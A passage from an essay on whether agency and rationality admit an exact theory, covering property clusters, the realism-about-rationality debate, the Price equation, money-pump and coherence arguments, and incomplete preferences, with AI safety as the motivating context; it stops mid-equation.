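The bacterium *E. coli* can pursue a goal without planning. It swims fairly straight for about a second, tumbles, then sets off in a random new direction. It compares the current concentration of a food chemical with the concentration a few seconds ago, and tumbles less often if the concentration is rising. Suppose it moves along a line and is equally likely to set off in either direction, but its runs are 30 micrometres long when the concentration is rising and 20 when it is falling. Each run then brings it 5 micrometres closer to the food on average, though it doesn't compare plans or know where the food is.

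A system can plan without maintaining itself, or maintain itself without planning. A chess engine plans moves far better than any person but does nothing to stay in existence, whereas the bacterium maintains itself and doesn't plan. A system's autonomy can also vary independently of its ability. Lassiter and Bent reproduce a scale by Feng and colleagues (2025) with five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose the role independently of what the system can do. For example, a developer might require a click before a language model runs each command, or let the same model run commands without waiting.

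A company is an awkward case for Ngo's requirement of coherence, since its sales department may promise customers something the engineers have refused to build. It is also hard to say where the company's planning stops and its managers' planning starts.

The choice of properties affects what counts as an agent. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition requires a language model that directs its own process and use of tools. A fixed script that pays the electricity bill every month seems to be an agent by OpenAI's definition but not by Anthropic's.

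### Adding up the properties

Bent (2025), whose framework the compendium uses, defines agenticness as "the degree to which a system exhibits characteristics commonly associated with an agent". This resembles the way Rosch and Mervis scored vehicles, and it works better for identifying typical agents than for deciding which systems are agents at all. Laurence and Margolis illustrate the problem with a rule that takes six features people associate with birds, such as flying, singing and nesting in trees, and subtracts the number an animal lacks from the number it has. A robin has all six, so it scores 6 − 0 = 6. A chicken has only one, laying eggs, so it scores 1 − 5 = −4, although it is certainly a bird.

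A total also depends on the weights. The bacterium scores higher than the language model if self-maintenance counts heavily, and lower if generality does. People who care about different things will choose different weights, so the score depends on the observer. More seriously, a low total need not mean low risk. A system that can't maintain itself and forgets everything overnight could still do great damage in an afternoon if it planned well and had access to a bank's computers.

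### What could hold the properties together

Agency would be more than a convenient label if it were what Boyd calls a homeostatic property cluster, a set of properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps them together, as a tiger's stripes, teeth and habits do. The important question is then whether some mechanism also keeps planning, persistence and world-modelling together.

Natural selection may explain why these properties occur together. An animal that hunts moving prey does better if it can predict where the prey will go, keep pursuing it when it disappears behind a rock, and choose a route that cuts it off. Each ability makes the others more useful, so we should expect them to evolve together. But selection has acted on bacteria for billions of years without making them plan. It seems to produce all these properties together only in creatures whose way of life rewards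 all of them, and it gives no reason to expect the same combination in machines that people build.

Training on long tasks is a better candidate for AI systems. Suppose a software agent gets each step right with probability 0.99 and any mistake ruins the task. It completes a ten-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰, about 0.90, but a hundred-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.37. If it learns to notice and repair nine mistakes in ten, its chance on the longer task rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, about 0.90. To repair mistakes, it has to remember what it was trying to do, predict what its commands should do, and find another way when they fail. Training that rewards only finished long tasks therefore favours persistence, world-modelling and planning together, whereas training on single answers favours persistence much less.

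Researchers could find out whether the properties go together by measuring them separately in many systems, but the tests have to be independent, and that is hard to achieve. Lassiter and Bent describe a test by Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) that scores a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. To score 3 for purpose, a system has to maintain its goals despite distractions or moderate disturbances. To score 3 for temporal commitment, it has to maintain long-term plans under mild disturbance. These two scores would probably rise together in any collection of systems, because they measure nearly the same thing. Planning and world-modelling are similarly hard to test independently, because a system can't compare plans without some way of predicting their results.

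Even a correlation between independent tests could mislead. Suppose that, of 100 systems, half plan well and half persist well. If the two abilities were unrelated, about 25 systems would have both, so finding 34 would suggest a link. But suppose 50 of the systems are large models, of which 80 per cent plan well and 80 per cent persist well, and the other 50 are small models, with 20 per cent for each. Even if the abilities were unrelated within each group, we would expect 32 large models and 2 small ones to have both, for the same total of 34.

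A defender of the cluster view could reply that size is then the mechanism that holds the properties together. That would be enough for rough predictions about the next large model, but a developer might still be able to build a large model that plans but gives up easily. Experiments that change one property and measure the others would be more informative. The properties would be more tightly bound if training a model only to make longer plans also made it harder to distract, or if impairing its memory of its goal also made it plan worse, even on short tasks.

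If these properties turn out not to vary together, "agent" will be more like "weed" than "tiger". Knowing that a system plans would then not help us predict whether it will keep pursuing a goal after its task ends, so we would need separate evidence for that. One benefit would be that developers could try to build systems with the useful properties but not the dangerous ones. A legislature could still define "AI agents" for its own purposes, but the definition wouldn't help anyone predict what those systems will do.

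If the properties associated with agency do tend to occur together, calling something an agent supports predictions about it, but only where the mechanism that links those properties operates. That mechanism can be less stable for software agents than for a species such as tigers, because AI companies can deliberately change how they train. A generalization about this year's software agents might therefore not hold under a new training method.

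### One infection, many signs

Someone who hopes for an exact theory can accept everything in the table and still deny that agency is only a cluster, because varied signs can have a single cause. Syphilis can begin with a painless sore, continue with a rash, and damage the heart or brain decades later. Signs differ between patients, some patients have none for years, and every sign also occurs in other diseases. A list of the symptoms would look like a case of family resemblance, yet a single bacterium causes them all. Laurence and Margolis make a related point about smallpox, which people once blamed on evil spirits or bad blood. People could think about the disease for centuries while knowing only symptoms that real cases might lack and other illnesses might share.

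On this view, planning, memory and world models are signs of an underlying property, something like the ability to steer the world towards an outcome. A bacterium doesn't need to plan, because it can usually find sugar by moving towards higher concentrations. A company needs plans and records because its markets are complicated and its projects take years. Unlike the lists, this view explains why the signs vary, and it predicts that a system which steers well in increasingly difficult surroundings will acquire more of them.

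The reply shows that overlapping features don't rule out an exact definition, just as graded ratings didn't rule one out for even numbers. It doesn't show that agency has one, because the signs of agency could have several causes, much as the name "jade" turned out to cover two minerals.

Syphilis was defined by a list of signs until researchers could find the bacterium under a microscope and a drug that killed it stopped the disease in all its forms. Steering has no comparable test yet, and the existing measures give conflicting results even for the reflex mouse. Like Bedau with his marble, López-Díaz and Gershenson object to equating agency with reaching a stable state, since a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell all do that, and only the cell produces the standards it maintains. They instead propose several conditions, some of which build on others, though they don't form a single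 sequence. A formalist would need to find one change to a system that, like the drug, weakens its planning, its persistence and its resistance to interference together while leaving its other abilities alone.

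## Evolutionary fitness: how exact a theory of agency could be

In September 2018, Richard Ngo asked whether rationality and intelligence are more like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity. If a 2-kilogram trolley moving at 3 metres a second hits a stationary 1-kilogram trolley and sticks to it, the total momentum stays at 6 kilogram-metres a second, so the pair moves off at 2 metres a second. Fitness, roughly an organism's success at leaving descendants, matters as much to biologists as momentum does to physicists. But no biologist can write down a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits, because the equation would have to describe the whole organism and everything around it. Ngo doesn't think this is for lack of effort.

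Ngo called the expectation that intelligence will turn out to be like momentum *realism about rationality*. He thought people who expect this find it natural to believe that one simple theory describes all intelligence and that there is an ideal way of making decisions. He doubted this view mainly because the examples we have (animal brains, human concepts and neural networks) are messy. People's ability to reason well about things their ancestors never met need not mean that intelligence has a simple underlying principle. Animals can also thrive in places their ancestors never saw, and we don't conclude from this that fitness has a simple formula.

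### A recipe or a heap of tricks

Before Ngo named the question, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) asked in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* whether efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple principles, as in physics, or have to be a collection of special-case solutions. They thought that simple principles might let people design AI systems transparent enough to be demonstrably safe, even far above the human level, and that without them such systems would probably be too complicated for proofs or advance control.

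The mathematical results they reviewed are mixed. A program of under a hundred lines can learn to predict any source of data as well as any computable method, but only with infinite computing power and in the limit of infinite data. With a finite amount of data, every learner has to guess, and the *No Free Lunch* theorems imply that its guesses succeed in some possible worlds and fail in others. For example, a learner that expects tomorrow to resemble today does well only in worlds where that is true.

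The evidence from nature is also mixed. Brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species, which suggests that evolution can make a cleverer animal by adding more of the same. That would be hard if intelligence were a collection of unrelated tricks, because the existing tricks would be little help in producing new ones. Complex learning also evolved separately in crows, parrots, elephants, primates and the group that includes octopuses. But humans are superb at seeing and finding their way and struggle to do long sums in their heads, so particular skills seem to evolve more easily than general ones. Salamon and colleagues concluded that the evidence weakly favours intelligibility, and called it extremely preliminary.

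Even if they are right, a simple recipe for intelligence needn't let us predict exactly what it produces. A baker can follow a short bread recipe without knowing where the holes will be. Similarly, someone might know how to make a brain or a neural network more capable by enlarging it, but have no idea what the larger one will try to do.

The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is still optimistic that AI can be understood in principle, but not about how well it is understood now. One of its pages, *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, compares today's AI to alchemy but holds that a chemistry of AI is possible. As evidence, *Is intelligence understandable in principle?* mentions that researchers have worked out that some AI systems say 9.11 is greater than 9.9 because they treat the numbers as dates. This example shows that people can understand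 parts of a network, but it does little to answer Ngo, since biologists can likewise understand an enzyme completely without having a formula for fitness.

### Exact mathematics with a messy input

Although nobody can calculate fitness from an organism's traits, biologists can measure it by counting. In *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014), the fitness of a type is the number of organisms of that type in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. In 1970, the American scientist George Price published an equation that connects fitness, measured in this way, to the change in the average value of any trait:

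change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is fitness and w̄ is average fitness. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average of the product wz minus the product of the averages of w and z, and it is positive when fitter types have higher values of the trait. Δz is the difference in the trait between a type's offspring and their parents, and E is the average over the population.

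Suppose a field has ten short plants, each 1 metre tall, and ten tall ones, each 2 metres tall. Each short plant leaves one descendant and each tall plant leaves three, all exactly like their parents.

- Average height: (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5
- Average fitness: (1 + 3) / 2 = 2
- Covariance: (1 × 1 + 3 × 2) / 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 0.5
- Change in average height: 0.5 / 2 + 0 = 0.25

The average should therefore rise to 1.75 metres. Counting the plants confirms this, since ten short and thirty tall plants have a total height of 70 metres, and 70 / 40 = 1.75. If the tall plants were tall partly because of good soil, and their offspring grew to only 1.8 metres, the second part of the equation would be −0.15 and the average would rise to 1.6 metres.

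The Price equation is always exact because it is algebra. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it by subtracting a trait's old average from its new one and regrouping the terms into two parts, one for changes in how common each type is and one for differences between ancestors and descendants. It applies to any two populations that we can link as ancestors and descendants, and researchers have used it to study the selection of music loops.

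Critics consider this generality a weakness. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield called the equation the mathematical equivalent of a tautology. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to always score one more goal than your opponent. Frank replies that he had called it a tautology himself, meaning that it expresses the same quantity in another form. Such rewriting can make further reasoning easier, as it does in much of mathematics. But Price offered the equation for deriving general relations and clarifying ideas, not for numerical calculation.

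The Price equation can't forecast the third generation without more information. If fitness stays at 1 and 3, the forty plants leave ten short and ninety tall ones, and the average rises to 1.9. We can calculate this only because we know how many plants there are of each type. The covariance has fallen to 0.375, which we couldn't have worked out from its earlier value alone. *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* makes the general point that predicting the covariance requires increasingly detailed facts about how traits vary in the population.

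Fitness may not stay at 1 and 3 either. A tall plant gains by taking light from short neighbours. When nearly every plant is tall, height brings little extra light, but the plant still has to grow a long stem. So no formula can give a plant's fitness from its own traits alone. With the theory, biologists can work out exactly what follows from a difference in fitness, but they have to find the difference by observation.

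### Do biologists need to know about fitness?

Abram Demski accepted that rationality is probably closer to fitness than to momentum, but denied that this weakens the case for studying it. He argued that if something like the theory of evolution exists for rational agents, we should want to find it. The theory of evolution explains many similarities between different animals, even though its models make unrealistic simplifying assumptions, such as generations that never overlap. Vanessa Kosoy added that mathematical models don't need perfectly crisp concepts. Even momentum isn't well defined in some curved spacetimes, and economists build useful models with a concept as fuzzy as demand.

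Rohin Shah agreed that what makes animals fit is a fascinating question, but said that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should study what happens when an animal takes one. He struggled to think of any way that insights about fitness affect ordinary people. Another participant suggested the advice not to overuse antibiotics, because overuse lets resistant bacteria take over. Shah thought doctors would have discovered the danger anyway, though later and after more deaths.

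He drew a lesson from this that helps Demski's case: an imprecise theory can be useful when people have to get everything right the first time. If AI systems became dangerous suddenly, researchers couldn't collect the evidence that Shah's preferred approach relies on. He still wasn't convinced that MIRI's approach was the right one. But MIRI's researchers expect roughly this situation, so the antibiotic example supports them more than it supports a general preference for studying the drug.

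Daniel Filan hopes for more than Demski does. He expects a theory of bounded rationality (good reasoning with limited time and memory) that is about as neat as electromagnetism. Even electromagnetism needs measured inputs, such as how each material responds to an electric field. For Filan, the pessimistic alternative is that theories of rationality can only be as precise as theories of liberalism or explanations of why the Industrial Revolution began in England. If he believed that, he would be less interested in ideal models such as AIXI and more interested in experiments on neural networks.

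Evolutionary fitness was a poor example for Ngo to give of a concept too vague for mathematics, because population genetics is full of mathematics. A sceptic would do better to compare agency to liberalism, which can guide people writing a constitution but has no equation that becomes exact once they have measured its inputs. Shah said that he had been imagining something like theories of liberalism. Demski agreed that it would make a big difference if theories of agency were like that, but he doesn't think they are.

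### Towers that leak

Shah's main argument is about how people build complicated things. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can rely on getting the sum, but in C the programmer has to remember that the sum may be too large for the space the computer has set aside for it. Engineers could build search engines on many layers of such abstractions, starting with logic gates, only because each layer predicts the behaviour of the one below so precisely that people working higher up can forget about it.

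Programmers call an abstraction leaky when it fails to hide the details beneath it. Rice and Manheim quote the software writer Joel Spolsky's claim that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky", and they count each leak as another assumption on which the whole structure depends. Errors compound from level to level, as they do over the steps of a software agent's long task. A theory that is right nine times in ten at each of five levels gives the right answer at the top only about 59 per cent of the time.

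Shah thinks an imprecise theory can support things one level above it, as when theories of management help people run companies, but can rarely support things two or more levels above. MIRI's theories would first have to change machine learning, which would then have to produce safe advanced AI, and he thought this was too many levels. He held this view with low confidence. He is more hopeful about rough ideas that concern AI systems directly. For example, he thinks it was important to clear up the confusion behind the claim that we could always just unplug a dangerous machine.

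Demski pointed out that biologists have built on the concept of fitness. According to *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022), William Hamilton used Price's mathematics to develop a unified theory of kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. A gene can spread by making an animal give up one offspring so that its full sibling can have three more, because the sibling has an even chance of carrying the same gene, and half of three is more than one. Shah granted that if biologists can estimate fitness well, the theory gives very precise predictions.

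Filan also doubted that errors must accumulate. A computer still works when some of its transistors fail, because the layers above allow for failures. For example, if we store a digit three times and each copy is independently wrong with probability 0.01, the majority is wrong with probability about 0.0003. This works because engineers know roughly how often parts fail. Shah doubted that a theory of rationality would come with such useful limits on its errors, since theories of why neural networks work on new data mostly lack them.

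Rice had first distinguished precise from imprecise theories in a forum essay, *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (riceissa, 2020), where HRAD stands for "highly reliable agent designs", a name for MIRI's research on agents. In a comment, David Manheim objected to the distinction, though the two later used it in their joint paper. He argued that every step up in abstraction loses some accuracy, and that a good theory lets us calculate how much. Economists use a model of rational buyers that they know is wrong, because they can begin to estimate how wrong it is. Psychologists describe buyers more accurately, but nobody can work out how their errors add up across a market.

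Manheim's version seems the better test. A rough theory of agency could support a good deal of engineering if its errors were known, and without that knowledge even an elegant theory could be dangerous. Shah's low expectations may well be right, but they rest on how few such limits exist for neural networks so far, rather than on anything about agency that rules them out.

### A safety case with few assumptions

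Demski also rejected the idea that safety depends on accurate prediction overall. In computer security, he said, people don't usually need an exact model of the attacker. They look for an argument that depends on few assumptions, each very likely to be true. One example is the one-time pad, an encryption method in which the sender combines a message with a key of the same length. If the key is truly random, stays secret and is never reused, an eavesdropper learns nothing about the message except its length, however clever she is and whatever computers she has.

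Shah answered that the assumptions must be about the system people actually build. If the theory is imprecise and the system is at least one level above it, nobody will be able to state those assumptions properly, much less be confident in them. The one-time pad illustrates his worry. Its security proof is sound, but one of the proof's few assumptions is that no key is reused. During the Second World War, the Soviet Union issued some pages of its key pads twice, and American codebreakers were able to read part of the traffic.

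The example doesn't refute Demski, because everyone knew from the proof exactly what to check. An estimate that the code was 99 per cent reliable would not have given anyone a reason to check the printing of the pads. A clerk can follow the instruction "never use a page twice", but developers of a neural network would not know what to look for if they had to check an assumption such as "the system has no goals beyond its task". Demski's approach needs a theory good enough to turn that kind of assumption into something more like the clerk's instruction.

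Kosoy's proposals come closer to meeting both of them. Her preferred plan is a mathematical definition of alignment, a practical algorithm, and a proof or strong evidence that the algorithm satisfies the definition. If that takes too long, she would settle for rigorous models of all the ways a system could fail, with informal arguments that a particular algorithm avoids those failures. Shah was more optimistic about these plans because they concern the system that developers will eventually build.

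### What each of them wants from a theory

None of the participants asks for a sharp boundary between agents and everything else. Shah asks for predictive exactness, but only from theories several steps removed from the systems he cares about. Filan hopes for predictive exactness once someone has measured the inputs. He would also like observer independence, and it troubles him that AIXI's behaviour depends on the programming language used to describe its possible worlds. Demski thinks any realistic theory of limited reasoners will depend on their hardware, and he doesn't ask for uniqueness because he doesn't believe in one true rationality. He mainly wants an explanation of how good reasoning works, which is not one of the four demands, but his kind of safety argument also needs a few statements exact enough to check.

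Ngo's original complaint was about predictive exactness. In a later restatement, he asked instead whether perfect rationality is well defined in the limit of very high intelligence, which would be a question about uniqueness. A wiki page about the debate is titled *Something like realism about rationality*, with "something like" included because people disagree even about what the debate is about.

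Much of the confusion came from the word "fitness". Shah was thinking of the function that turns an organism's traits into success, which nobody can write down, while Demski was thinking of the theory that uses the concept of fitness. Sceptics who point to the missing function and defenders who point to the Price equation can both be right. Agency is similar. Expected utility theory specifies exactly what an ideal agent will do given its goals and beliefs, but someone still has to find out what those goals and beliefs are.

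The missing measurement matters more for AI safety than for plant breeding. A plant breeder can count this year's seedlings and use the result next year, but the developers of a powerful AI system, like the Viking scientists, may get no second try. Even with a theory of agency as good as population genetics, they would still need a way to measure their particular system's goals.

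## The money pump: whether strong optimization makes agency sharp

Someone who accepts that animals and today's AI systems are messy agents can still expect the mess to disappear as agents get stronger. The argument compares agents to heat engines. Real engines lose heat through friction and leaks in different ways, but the closer an engine comes to Carnot's ideal, the smaller these losses are and the better his theory describes it. Similarly, a weak agent can get by with muddled preferences, but pressure to perform should remove them until the agent is close to ideal. Agency would then be exact in the limit, even if it is vague for bacteria and thermostats.

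Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended this idea for both beliefs and goals. On beliefs, Richard Ngo's essay *Against strong bayesianism* quotes him as writing that whatever approximation a reasoner uses, "both its failures and successes will be explainable in terms of Bayesian probability theory". On goals, Yudkowsky argues that an agent whose choices fit no consistent utility function will end up wasting things it wants. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) argues against this second claim and collects many statements of it from the AI safety literature, including one that any system either acts like an expected-utility maximizer or "throws away resources".

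In 2020 Ngo restated his doubts, which he had first put as a choice between momentum and fitness. He now thought the core disagreement was over how much we can learn about the AI systems that worry us from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence. His comparison with biology still applies, because it is hard to say what a perfectly fit organism would be. It might live forever or have infinitely many children, and thinking about such creatures would not have helped anyone discover evolution.

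### Paying to go round in circles

Suppose a program manages a delivery van. It prefers a Renault to a Fiat, a Ford to a Renault and a Fiat to a Ford, and it will pay a dollar to swap its van for one it prefers. It starts with a Fiat and 100 dollars. A dealer swaps the Fiat for a Renault, the Renault for a Ford, and the Ford for the original Fiat, and collects a dollar each time. After one round the program has its original van and 97 dollars, and after 33 rounds it has one dollar left. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. The program followed its preferences at every step, but by its own standards it ended up worse off than if it had done nothing.

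Few dealers will know exactly which trades would exploit an agent's circular preferences, but Yudkowsky thinks that training penalizes such preferences without a dealer. A training process that grades later outcomes will give lower grades to strategies that use up resources only to return to where they started. He says natural selection does the same, and that this is why animals mostly behave as if they ranked the things they want.

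The result that connects consistent choices with utility is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. It concerns *lotteries*, which give various outcomes with stated probabilities, and it needs four conditions, or axioms:

- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
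- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30 per cent chance of X to a 30 per cent chance of Y when the other 70 per cent brings the same thing in both cases. The same holds for any other percentage above zero.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

An agent satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any lotteries with probabilities p and q over the same outcomes,

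the agent prefers p to q exactly when p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … > q₁u(x₁) + q₂u(x₂) + …

The preferences determine u except for the choice of zero and unit. For agents of this kind, the theorem therefore gives a single quantity that everyone who studies the same preferences will find, unlike the rival measures of goal-directedness.

Game theory has a matching result about beliefs. *Justifiability and Dominance* (Battigalli, 2026) presents the theorem, which researchers have rediscovered many times, that an action is best under some belief if and only if no other action, or random mixture of actions, beats it in every case. Suppose a shop must stock one product for a season that will be either wet or dry. Umbrellas earn 10 if it is wet and nothing if it is dry, sunhats earn the reverse, and scarves earn 4 either way. Whatever the probability of a wet season, either umbrellas or sunhats earn at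 least 5 on average, so no belief about the weather makes scarves the best choice. Tossing a coin between umbrellas and sunhats also beats scarves in every case, because it earns 5 on average in either kind of weather. If scarves earned 6, however, they would be the best choice for anyone who put the probability of a wet season between 0.4 and 0.6, and no mixture of the other two would beat them in both kinds of weather.

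So a shop that never makes a plainly wasteful choice acts as if it had a definite belief about the weather, which is weaker than having one. A commenter on *Winning isn't enough*, an essay on whether success can settle how we should reason, makes the same point, regarding the probabilities that such theorems produce as only a mathematical device for describing behaviour. The theorem also assumes that the shop already has a consistent way of scoring outcomes, because it starts from the shop's earnings.

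### A utility function for every twitch

In 2018 Rohin Shah argued that we can't infer from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem whether AI systems will pursue goals, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function if utility can depend on the whole history of what happens. A function that gives 1 to the history in which the van program goes round 33 times, and 0 to every other history, makes the program a perfect maximizer. By that standard, the 99 dollars it spends are not a loss. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace considers a creature that only twitches, which is also perfectly coherent if its utility function returns 1 for whatever it does.

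Shah's second argument is about a world that an AI system could predict perfectly. The system would have no use for probabilities there, and the theorem would require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes. If the case for catastrophic risk is sound, it should still work in such a world. But nobody could infer that a machine will take over the world merely because it prefers A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C.

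The obvious reply is to limit what utility may depend on. If it depends only on the type of van and the amount of money, and more money is better, then no utility function fits the van program. We can sometimes show that an agent is irrational even without knowing what information it has. Suppose a traveller pays 10 dollars on Monday to cancel a hotel room and 10 dollars on Tuesday to book it again, although he could have kept the room until Tuesday for nothing and cancelled it then for the same fee. New information on each day can't excuse him, because waiting until Tuesday would have saved him 20 dollars if he turned out to want the room, and lost him nothing if he didn't. de Oliveira and Lamba (2019), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, prove that no information the agent might have learned along the way could justify a sequence of actions if and only if an argument of this type shows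 that the agent could have done better.

This requires us to know that the traveller cares about money and the room. Shah objects that we can't assume the corresponding fact about an AI system. Yudkowsky replies that training would eliminate strange preferences about histories, because an agent with an infinite love of going round in circles would score badly on almost any task. Another participant answered that this supplies a step that Yudkowsky's earlier writing had left out. The argument has two parts: something makes the agent care about outcomes, and an able agent that cares about outcomes will do alarming things. Training on outcomes is a good candidate for what makes the agent care, but it is a fact about how companies build AI systems, not a theorem.

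Shah accepts all of this. He thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems, and denies only that mathematics shows it. Vanessa Kosoy disagrees with him about what follows for AI safety but agrees that his argument is correct. She reads Yudkowsky as saying that *if* a system is goal-directed, expected utility is the right way to model it, and she thinks even this tells us little until we add constraints on the utility function. Shah's objection therefore refutes the strong claim that coherence implies goals, but leaves open the weaker claim that goal-directed systems become coherent under optimization pressure.

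Grace defends something like the weaker claim. AI Impacts, the research group that published her essay, says in its wiki that coherence is compatible with any behaviour, but that agents still face some pressure towards it. When an agent notices that it keeps paying for the same van, its reason to change is less clear than it looks. The van program's preferences, followed round the circle, rank a Fiat above the same Fiat plus 3 dollars. Preferences like these can favour becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more so. The pressure towards coherence has to come from something that stays fixed while the preferences change, such as a training score, a budget or the need to survive.

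### The egg and the album

Thornley's criticism concerns completeness, the first of the four axioms. He describes a person choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album who prefers neither. If she were indifferent, as she would be between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one side would make her prefer that side. But she may well still have no preference between the album and the egg plus a dollar. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. Choosing at random when she has to pick one doesn't make her indifferent. People with such gaps violate completeness, so no utility function represents their preferences. Robert Aumann doubted in 1962 that rationality requires a definite preference between every two lotteries.

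A gap seems to make her exploitable. Suppose she has the egg and a dollar and can trade them for the album. She prefers neither option, so she may trade. A dealer then offers her the egg alone for the album. Again she prefers neither, so she may accept. She now has only the egg, although she could have kept the dollar too, and she knew about both trades beforehand.

But her preferences didn't require her to trade at either step. Thornley points out that she is safe if she never chooses an option after turning down one she prefers to it. She has already turned down the egg and a dollar, so she won't accept the egg alone, and she keeps the album. Following this rule never makes her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. It protects her from every money pump of this kind, even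 though she has no utility function.

He also points out limits of the theorems that people cite in support of coherence. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention exploitation. The results about exploitable bettors constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The *complete class theorem*, a relative of the result about scarves, links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022, but his arguments for the other three assume completeness, so they are unsupported if his argument for completeness fails.

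John Wentworth and David Lorell reply in *Why not subagents* that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete them. Suppose a program cares about speed and safety but has no way of trading one against the other, so it accepts a change only if neither score falls. Each month it gets one of two equally likely offers: speed rises by 3 and safety falls by 1, or safety rises by 3 and speed falls by 1. The program refuses every offer and never improves. If it committed in advance to accepting both kinds, each score would rise by 1 a month on average. From then on it would behave as if it maximized the sum of the two scores.

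Thornley answered that they had considered only one way of deciding with incomplete preferences, which he calls a myopic veto rule. He agrees that the veto rule leads to waste, but under his own rule an agent may accept any offer in a gap, and can look ahead to see that accepting both kinds beats accepting neither.

Both sides seem to be right about different things. If the program may toss a coin between plans, then any plan that can't gain speed or safety without losing some of the other is the best plan under *some* weighting of the two. An observer can therefore always fit a utility function to such a plan after the program carries it out. But the program's preferences don't determine the weighting beforehand, so the program might choose as if safety counted double this year and half next year. The pressure to avoid waste makes each choice look like expected-utility maximization, but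 it doesn't make the next choice predictable.

Numbers may also be the wrong way to represent some goals. In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo contrasts utility functions with models of how one wants the world to be. He calls utility functions "global but shallow", because they score every possible world by fairly simple features, and the models "local but deep". Someone designing a cathedral has a detailed idea of how the parts should fit together, and works towards it. She may have no answer if asked what chance of a slightly worse cathedral would be worth a smaller chance of a better one. She could be extremely good at building cathedrals without ever needing an answer.

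### An engine nobody can build

The comparison with Carnot's engine also requires an ideal for agents to approach, and some agents have none. Suppose a coin is tossed until it lands heads, which first happens on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the prize is then worth 2ⁿ units of utility. Each possible n adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, and an agent can't use expected utility to choose between two options if both are infinite. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves a more general result. If an agent gives some probability to every computable hypothesis about the world, and its utilities have no upper limit, then under fairly plausible assumptions the expected utility of every policy is undefined. Such an agent can't use expected utility to rank its options. A ceiling on utility solves the problem, but then the ideal exists only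 for some utility functions, and money pump arguments don't determine where the ceiling should be.

Where the ideal does exist, Ngo argues in *Against strong bayesianism* that it may be a different type of thing from a good reasoner. He adapts Ned Block's machine that looks up its answers, describing a table that contains the best action for every sequence of observations that could occur in the next million years. The table would behave like an ideal superintelligence for that time, but nobody would study it to learn about advanced AI, because it does no thinking. Ngo argues that the ideal Bayesian reasoner, which assigns a probability to every possible world and works out what each would look like, resembles the table more than it resembles a scientist. In his dialogue, Alice tries to become more like the ideal, and Bob has to tell her to use common sense when she refuses to learn anything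 new from old evidence, since an ideal reasoner has already drawn every conclusion from it, and again when she seriously considers whether an evil demon is deceiving her.

A commenter replied that people misuse Carnot's theory if they expect it to build engines. The equations don't make an engine more efficient by themselves, but they show an engineer where the losses are. The commenter compared this with knowing optics, which doesn't sharpen anyone's eyesight but can help us work out that a line that looks bent is straight. This is a fair defence of using the ideal to find mistakes, but it doesn't support the claim that strong agents will come to resemble the ideal, which the limit argument needs.

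The resemblance is doubtful because the ideal agent never has to limit its thinking. The video game player in *Embedded Agency* may not know which game he is playing, but he always knows what follows from the things he does know. A real agent has to decide how much to think, and the right amount depends on its hardware. Suppose a robot has two seconds to catch a falling glass. On a slow chip, a rough method takes one second and catches the glass six times in ten, while a careful method takes four seconds and is always too late. On a chip four times as fast, the careful method takes one second and catches the glass nine times in ten. So there may be no single ideal for limited agents to approach, only a different best program for each machine and set of tasks.

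Computer scientists have met a similar problem. A program's exact running time depends on the computer, but how that time grows with the size of the task mostly doesn't. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian used this idea to define a looser ideal for agents, which a program meets if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well as the best program on the original machine. Kosoy expects general intelligence to work in a similar way, with a fairly simple algorithm that is optimal in a rough sense and a long list of improvements for particular hardware. Abram Demski points to *logical induction*, a method MIRI researchers published in 2016, which describes how a reasoner with limited computing power can keep improving its estimates of mathematical claims it hasn't yet proved. Demski says it was meant to make ideal rationality more realistic, though it still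 needs a massive amount of computing. Ngo has since changed his mind and says he now holds a view very close to the realism he once criticized.

### What selection can guarantee

If the ideal agent is out of reach, we can ask instead what a process that selects for performance must produce. Wentworth calls results of this kind *selection theorems*. A simple example comes from plants that live for one year in a climate where wet and dry years are equally common. A seed that germinates in a wet year leaves three seeds, and one that germinates in a dry year dies. A seed that waits underground survives either way. If every seed germinates, the population triples until the first dry year and then disappears. If a fraction f germinates each year, the population multiplies by 1 + 2f in a wet year and by 1 − f in a dry one, so that over one year of each kind it multiplies by

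(1 + 2f)(1 − f) = 1 + f − 2f²

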